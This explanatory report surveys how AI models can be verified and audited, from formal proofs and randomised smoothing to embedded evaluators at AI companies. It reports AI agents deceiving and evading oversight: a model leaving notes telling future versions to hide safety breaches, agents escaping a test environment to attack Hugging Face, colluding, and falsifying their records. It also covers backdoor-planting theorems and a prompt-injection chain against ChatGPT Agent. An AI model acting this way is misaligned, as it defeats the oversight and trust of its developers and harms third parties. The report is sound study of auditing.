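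Memory is one obstacle to verification, because a leading verifier normally has to fit the network's weights and its own tables of bounds on one chip. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting the work between two chips. One halved peak memory, but on a six-layer network it loosened the bounds by more than 700, which would make them useless for most purposes. The other left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by only 34–39%.

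Language models are also hard to verify because they have far too many possible inputs to try one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verification is practical only for sets of inputs with a structure that a program can exploit, such as all the sentences that fit a given grammar. The set of everything a programmer might type has no such structure.

### What the proofs leave out

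Proofs about language can be narrow, as the contest's sentence classifier shows. The classifier is meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a question, drew the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers, and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

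Verifiers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues counted one result from the winning verifier that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a property proved by a small margin may fail when the model runs. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce a proof for every property they report as proved. An auditor could then check the proof with a separate program instead of trusting the verifier.

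### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee without analysing a network's units, so it works on large models and needs only black-box access. Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each, and has the model label them. The most common label is the *smoothed classifier*'s answer.

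Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change as long as the change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

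The formula gives the shortest distance at which the runner-up could catch up with the leading label. Changing the image by a distance r moves all the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. At a distance of 0.64, the move is 1.28 standard deviations and both probabilities could be 50%. At any shorter distance, the leading label stays ahead.

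If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a guarantee with a radius of 0.64 covers a change of almost 0.64 to a single value. But if an attacker changes all 150,528 values in one of VGGNet16's images equally, the guarantee covers a change of only about 0.0017 to each, less than half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The certificate covers one image at a time, and it applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original model. The auditor has to estimate pA and pB from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. The certificate also doesn't show that the label is right, because a model that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can get a certificate for the wrong label.

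### Why "harmless" has no such formula

A program can check whether a model still labels an image "stop sign", but "harmless" is too vague to check in this way. For example, the same accurate description of a security flaw helps a programmer repair it and an intruder exploit it.

An auditor could replace "every answer is harmless" with a condition that a program can check, such as "a second model labels every answer harmless". Proving this would show only how the second model labels the answers, and some of those labels may be wrong.

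Text also has no good equivalent of a small change to an image. A guarantee could cover all requests within a certain number of edits of the original, but these could include requests that deserve a different answer, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning. The guarantee could also exclude paraphrases that deserve the same answer, since a paraphrase may replace every word.

### Backdoors that nobody can efficiently find

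Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied what happens when a client pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. In their example, a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which tells it how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. They proved that the company can hide such a backdoor from two kinds of auditor:

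| | Auditor who can only query the model | Auditor who has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Any classifier | Models trained with *random Fourier features*, a method that combines many randomly chosen waves, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| **What the auditor can't do efficiently** | Find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
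| **Assumption** | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems, on which cryptographers and statisticians have worked for years, have no efficient solution |

"Efficiently" means in time that doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. An auditor could succeed with unlimited computing power or a fast solution to the underlying problem.

A company can fool an auditor who has the weights by running the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers the method uses. An auditor who checked the code and data would find nothing wrong. The client could supply the random numbers or demand proof that the company chose them fairly, but either safeguard works only if the client already knows exactly which training method it wants.

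Both theorems show what a dishonest developer could do, but neither is evidence that any existing language model has a backdoor. The theorem about querying doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights. The theorem about weights covers only simple models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that it doesn't extend to ordinary pre-trained models because it relies on weights drawn from a known random distribution, and training changes weights in ways that nobody can describe so exactly.

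The theorems also limit what verifiers can do. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input can alter their answers, and a company could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A fast verifier that proved the honest classifiers robust could not prove a backdoored one robust, because it wouldn't be. The verifier would therefore detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. So no fast verifier could work for that method. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

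### Later results on hidden backdoors

Other cryptographers have since extended the theorems, some of them to language models. Kalavasis and colleagues proved in 2024 that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a language model even from someone who has its weights. Their proof uses a cryptographic tool for scrambling programs, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the result holds only if the models without a backdoor also contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models don't.

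*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a language-model backdoor that no efficient attacker can trigger without knowing the secret, even with access to the weights. The backdoor isn't fully undetectable, so an auditor might notice something odd in the model but have no way to make the model misbehave. Failing to trigger a suspicious part of a model is therefore poor evidence that that part is harmless.

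*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* claims a stronger kind of concealment, in which no algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. If the proof is right, even a breakthrough in solving hard mathematical problems would not help an auditor find a backdoor in the models the proof covers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels in the training data can't make the rule for recognising triggers cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Most published attacks on language models work this way. The attacker can only plant a rule that a model can learn from labelled examples. If 1,000 examples are enough to teach a model the rule, an auditor with 1,000 similar examples can learn it too by repeating the training.

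However, the auditor needs examples correctly labelled as containing the trigger or not, and the agency has none. Kaneko states that his theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. The theorem also excludes attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The client may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

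A program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong illustrates the idea. To add 20 and 30 safely, a user picks a random number, such as 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the two answers, 27 and 23. All three calculations are right at least 55% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be 50. An attacker who had made the program fail on 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum.

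The paper proves that similar methods remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to certain kinds of function, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees (which reach an answer through a few yes-or-no tests). The methods need only black-box access and require no assumptions about the model beyond what the client can check directly.

Randomised smoothing can't guarantee protection against a backdoor, because it queries the model at points close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs at all of them. The methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead query random points from the whole range of ordinary inputs. The attacker must leave the outputs at most of these points uncorrupted for the model to look accurate.

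Nobody has shown that the method works for the agency's assistant. The method would need a rule for turning a request for code into several random requests and combining the answers into the right code. Such a rule is known for addition but not for programming. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

### Designing systems to come with proofs

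Proving things about a finished model is hard partly because nobody designed it with a proof in mind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building AI systems that come with safety guarantees. Such a system needs a *world model* (a mathematical description of how its actions affect the world), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the effects described by the world model against the specification.

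Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that an AI system is safe instead of leaving others to find its faults, because society already requires high safety standards of critical infrastructure and AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. They think such demonstrations could be feasible and that the resulting systems could compete with those that have no guarantees.

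Critics object that writing the world model and the specification is harder than checking the proof, and that the guarantee is only as good as these are. A small example is a problem in the 2026 verification contest, where verifiers had to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The world model was a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics. A correct proof would cover only this approximation. Whether a real drone stays stable in a gust of wind depends on how accurate the approximation is, which an engineer has to test by experiment.

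The difficulty is much greater when the harm involves people or living things. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says one group of proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists still can't account for much of the DNA and RNA in the human body, so they couldn't write down which molecules are harmless.

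Supporters can reply that AI may make the mathematics much easier, and that a guarantee about part of a system is better than none. This seems right for narrow systems like the drone's controller, where the world model is mostly physics. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose world model would have to include the people who use it.

### Proving the output instead of the model

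An agency that can't prove anything useful about its assistant may still be able to prove something about the code the assistant writes. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a program, a statement about it and a proof of that statement. A small, separate part of Lean checks every step of the proof. The assistant can write the program and the proof, and the agency doesn't have to trust the assistant, because Lean will reject an invalid proof whether it results from a mistake or a backdoor.

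Suppose the agency asks for a function that calculates a weekly payment from a claimant's income, and specifies that the payment must always be between £0 and £200 and must never rise when income rises. The assistant could return a function that pays everyone £0, with a valid proof that it meets the specification. The agency could add that a claimant with no income must get £200, but a function that pays £200 to those claimants and nothing to anyone else would still pass.

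The specification therefore needs as much scrutiny as the code would have had. For a benefit payment, the agency can take most of the specification from the legislation, which might set the payment at £200 minus half the claimant's income, with a minimum of £0. Once someone has checked that the specification matches the law, a valid proof covers every possible income, which no number of tests could do.

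The proof covers only the function. It would not show whether the assistant had copied a password while working, or whether another part of the website sends the payment to the wrong account. A doctored compiler like Thompson's could also turn a proven program into a faulty one.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who used AI only to write verified software and gave up on generally capable AI would fall behind those who didn't. The agency faces a smaller version of the same trade-off. Requiring a proof for the payment calculation is probably worth the effort, because the rule is exact and mistakes would affect many people. For a change to the website's layout, writing the specification could take longer than having a programmer read the code.

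## Auditing a closed model inside the company that makes it

The agency's fourth claim is that the programmers get the audited model and that nobody tampers with it or reads their messages. If the agency rents a closed model, this is partly a claim about the company that runs the model. The agency can run statistical tests on the answers, but it can't see who has the passwords to the company's servers. It also can't see the training data, where someone might have planted the trigger that the third claim is about. For both, the agency has to rely on what someone else has seen inside the company.

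### What an auditor can learn only from inside

Training leaves a long record that customers never see, including saved versions of the model, its attempts at practice tasks, the rewards it received and any alerts from monitoring programs. A finished model may show no sign of an incident during training, especially if the developer later trained the symptom out of it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes one such incident, which the public knows about because OpenAI chose to publish it. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and breaches of safety requirements from the user.

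Companies also use models that they have not released, and perhaps never will. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without the company's permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. A customer cannot test this, because it depends on what the agents can access inside the company and who is monitoring them.

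Monitoring of AI agents is just as hard to judge from outside. If a company says that a program checks its agents' actions for misbehaviour, an auditor would want to know what share of the agents' work the program covers, how many alerts it raised last month and what the staff did about them. Whether anyone could steal the model's weights depends on similar details, such as how many machines hold a copy and whether one employee could export it alone.

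Internal documents can also show whether a company followed its own procedures. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. METR saw an internal team's unredacted draft review and the evidence Anthropic had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's capability thresholds. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions the argument depended on. METR could not publish the answers, so although readers know it asked the right sort of question, they have to trust its judgement of the replies.

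METR has worked closely with Anthropic and still disagreed with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the section relied on a survey about how Anthropic's models were used, and the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. This finding does not show that the risk was high.

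### What certificates and penetration tests attest

The agency will probably receive a security certificate from the company's sales staff long before it hears from an evaluator like METR. Two kinds of certificate are common.

A *SOC 2* report gives an accountancy firm's opinion of a company's controls, such as its rules for granting and removing access to servers. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. An *ISO/IEC 27001* certificate attests that the company manages its information security as an international standard requires. The company has to identify its risks, choose controls for them and review how well those controls work.

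Both apply only within a stated scope. A company might get a certificate for the service that handles customers' messages but not for the research computers where it trains models. That certificate would support the part of claim 4 about reading the programmers' messages, but would be no evidence about whether an employee could tamper with the weights during training. The agency should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which lists the system's boundaries and any controls that failed when the accountants tested them.

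In a *penetration test*, the company pays skilled attackers to try to break in. As with failed attacks on a model, a failure to break in shows only that these testers didn't find a way in with the time and targets they were given. The agency should ask whether the testers were allowed to try to reach the weights, and whether they came back to check the repairs.

None of these documents covers how the model behaves. A company could have excellent control over its servers and still be protecting a model that contains a backdoor.

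Some flaws also lie between the model and the ordinary software around it, where conventional penetration tests and tests of the model's answers are both likely to miss them. For example, in 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the whole chain succeeded about half the time.

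OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the product, which helped CAISI's staff understand how the parts fitted together, and OpenAI could repair the flaws as soon as it heard about them. An outsider might eventually have found the same flaws, but without a contact at OpenAI would have had to publish them, keep quiet, or send an email without knowing whether the right person would read it. A 50% success rate understates the risk, because an attacker who can try twice would succeed at least once about 75% of the time if the attempts are independent.

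The result shows that this version of ChatGPT Agent had a serious flaw. It doesn't show how many others remained after the repair.

### Four levels of assurance

Anyone who hears that a company "passed an audit" needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | What the auditor assesses | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
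|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information that the company provides | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well, with more non-public information | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet feasible |
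| AAL-4 | The full range, well enough to rule out deception on any point that matters | Nothing that would let the company mislead the auditor about such a point | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as models no more than a year behind the best. When they wrote, most outside assessments fell short of that level because they used only public information and public products. Developers that gave more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. These contracts left developers with substantial influence over when the assessment happened, what it covered and what the assessor could publish.

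The third and fourth levels need techniques that don't yet exist in usable form, and more organised auditing than the industry has. To rule out deception, an auditor would need independent evidence that the training records are genuine and that no training run is missing, because the company might have altered the records or kept a second set. Methods such as hardware attestation might supply some of this evidence, but attesting which software a chip loaded is far easier than accounting for everything a large company did with its chips over a year. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research on these methods and for early trials.

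They also want audit findings to expire. An accurate conclusion may become misleading within weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. Each finding should therefore list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. A SOC 2 report covering last year can become outdated in the same way, although buyers often treat it as a description of the present.

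### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so their analysis should not be treated as a check on it.

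METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms, which makes it a good case for working out what a limited inquiry can establish. Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use or only for testing?
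2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking benchmark contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question and chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but neither was within the period.

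The first visit lasted two days and was meant to be the only one. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can show what intruders did but is a poor basis for estimating how many there were. After the investigators reported the gap, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

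To check how complete their dataset was, the investigators then drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. By the 3/n rule, even if they had found the agent behind all 100 messages, up to 3% of messages could still have come from agents missing from the data. The check is still far better than accepting OpenAI's word, and an auditor could do the same with any set of records that can be compared with a second source.

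The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for other matters, including its attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed nothing to contradict this, but while they could ask for more data, they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had never released. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There may have been good reasons to lock away a model that had just led an attack, but this left the investigators with a record of what happened and few ways to test why. For example, they could not repeat the task with a clearer instruction to see whether the model still attacked.

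Three investigators had six days, so to read everything, each would have had to finish about 72 transcripts a day. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. Sol was also one of the models whose agents had used the message board. METR didn't notice any specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but states that it can't rule this out.

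OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private report. The investigators could state on the first page whether anything important to their conclusions was missing, and they wrote that nothing was, except where the text noted it. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

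Some conclusions survive these terms much better than others.

| Conclusion | How well it survives |
|---|---|
| Agents that should have been isolated worked together, and about 700 joined the attack | Well. The evidence is in the agents' messages and transcripts, though the number is approximate. |
| Some agents tried to falsify the record of what they had done | Well. Clear examples establish it, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of transcripts. |
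| The agents mainly wanted to learn how their task would be scored | Fairly well. It fits their written reasoning, but AI agents did much of the sorting and nobody could experiment on the main model. |
| No agent succeeded in erasing its own transcript | Weakly. A successful erasure would also remove the evidence of it, and METR doesn't rule this out. |
| The incident was isolated, or OpenAI has fixed its cause | Not at all. The inquiry did not examine either. |

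The conclusions that hold up best are about things that happened, and several of them are embarrassing for OpenAI. Readers can accept the embarrassing conclusions more readily than the reassuring ones, as with unflattering results in a system card. Restrictive terms weaken the reassuring conclusions much more.

A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the sort of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash, by law if necessary. METR thought the inquiry set an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a crisis. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI didn't have to let anyone in, and the extra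 data it later supplied greatly improved the result, but the investigators got that data because OpenAI agreed to provide it.

### From pledges to contracts

The incident led the companies to promise outside assessors more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access". Later that month, the leaders of several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that included independent evaluation but did not specify how to carry it out.

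Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

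The main issue in the negotiations was who would control the reports. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

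Anthropic then announced better terms for one evaluator, METR. On 15 October, it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

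This is the highest of the three tiers of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced it. A claim that "an outside organisation evaluated Claude" could therefore refer to any of three very different arrangements.

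On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. Each has its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developer, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
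- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for another test of its monitoring.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training.
- **Goodfire** will study models' internal workings during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

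ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links this work to its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge, which promised more.

### How the terms limit what a reader can infer

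The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo's has the most detailed public terms of the four arrangements. The table also includes a pilot in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of model design | Code, data, training results and saved versions, for agreed claims, models and periods | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices and with an escort |
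| **Choice of staff** | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, with the same exceptions | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Some technical staff |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose that it had |
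| **Publication** | No prior approval | Two reports; statements by employees need OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence | A broad summary, while OpenAI received a 61-page report |

A reassuring report covers only the models and periods the evaluator could examine. If METR finds nothing seriously wrong in OpenAI's largest run, an unusual experiment on a smaller model might still go wrong in a way that the large run didn't. Within the largest run, METR sets its own priorities, which makes a clean result more convincing than if OpenAI had selected the transcripts.

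**Choice of staff.** Employees can direct an evaluator to problems that nobody thought to check for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". If the company chooses which employees may talk to the evaluator, an admission of a problem is still good evidence, but an absence of complaints is weak evidence that there are no problems, because the employees with complaints may have been left out.

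Von Arx also objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who haven't been approved, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. If an employee who hasn't been approved contacts an Apollo assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well discourage an employee with something awkward to report.

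CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make them poor sources for an auditor whatever the reason for the dismissals.

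A redaction does less harm when the evaluator can tell readers that the missing material is important. If Apollo writes that OpenAI withheld the main evidence for a conclusion, readers know they have only Apollo's word for it. In the pilot, the evaluators could not reveal redactions at all, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether they found nothing else or OpenAI removed the rest. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

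CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. A reader can conclude that outsiders found real flaws in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, but has only OpenAI's word that it works now.

The rule about employees' statements creates a similar gap. If a researcher tells Apollo that the team ignored an alert, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the alert in the records or OpenAI formally confirms the story. Otherwise, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is still useful to readers.

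By these measures, METR's position at Anthropic is much stronger than Apollo's at OpenAI. It fits the description of AAL-2 better than AAL-1, because METR can look across the company and has to rely less on Anthropic's statements. METR is still far from able to rule out deception, because Anthropic controls the systems that METR searches and six people cannot read everything a large company writes. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and advises treating the findings as those of a pilot.

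Krell's objection applies most strongly to a general verdict that Anthropic is safe. Six people could thoroughly examine a narrower question, such as whether the company investigated every serious monitoring alert in October.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

The companies most often say they control what evaluators see and publish because trade secrets could reach their rivals. According to Reuters, possible precautions include having employees watch the evaluators and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

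These worries have a basis, since evaluators are small organisations that would make attractive targets for a thief. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with internal documents from several AI companies would be worth much more effort to attack. Privacy is also a good reason for some limits, since these companies handle the messages of millions of customers and most audits don't require reading them.

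A company may want to protect information that a reader needs. How a model was trained, for example, is a trade secret, but it may also be the best evidence of why the model misbehaves. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, thinks evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

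Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep some test questions private from developers. Having an employee watch the evaluators at work would protect the company's secrets but expose those questions.

One partial solution is for the evaluator to see the sensitive material but publish only a conclusion. Apollo Research argues that this makes a developer's claims more credible without disclosing anything confidential. It adds that detecting whether a model is scheming against its developer takes specialised skill, which an outside group can develop by working with many companies. A ban on working at two companies at once would reduce that advantage.

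The solution requires readers to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator is competent and free to report what it finds. Readers can look at its record for evidence of both. For example, METR published criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which makes its approval more credible when it gives it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, also argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them, because a company's own staff know its systems best. This is true, but it is also why evaluators want to talk to those staff, so it doesn't support restricting those conversations.

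### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for money has a reason to please it. Financial auditors have long had this conflict of interest, and AI evaluators have it in several forms.

METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses. It relies on donors, and announced in August 2026 that they had committed around $71 million in six months. It accepts free use of the companies' models for its experiments, and used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators used it to read transcripts, so it gave them little reason to favour OpenAI. But an organisation with less money could not have done this analysis without the free access.

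Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has closer ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture and will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead it. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. This appears to conflict with the condition about other significant business in the evaluators' letter. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. The work may well be honest, but a favourable report from a business partner deserves less weight than the same report from METR.

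Goodfire is an ambiguous case. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work could help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, but findings written mainly for OpenAI are less useful to members of the public trying to judge the company.

An evaluator that doesn't need a company's money still depends on the company for access. METR admits that during the Hugging Face inquiry its staff were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, although they stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, which must also affect evaluators who don't mention it.

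*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping around for a sympathetic auditor. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. These measures would reduce the conflicts, but auditors will still have some reason to stay on good terms with companies as long as companies can refuse them access.

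### What the law requires

A legal right of entry for auditors would change this. So far, lawmakers have done more to make companies report on themselves than to require them to admit auditors.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty. The law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This attack began in an evaluation and injured nobody. The public learned about it anyway, but a company that wanted to keep quiet about a similar attack might have been free to do so.

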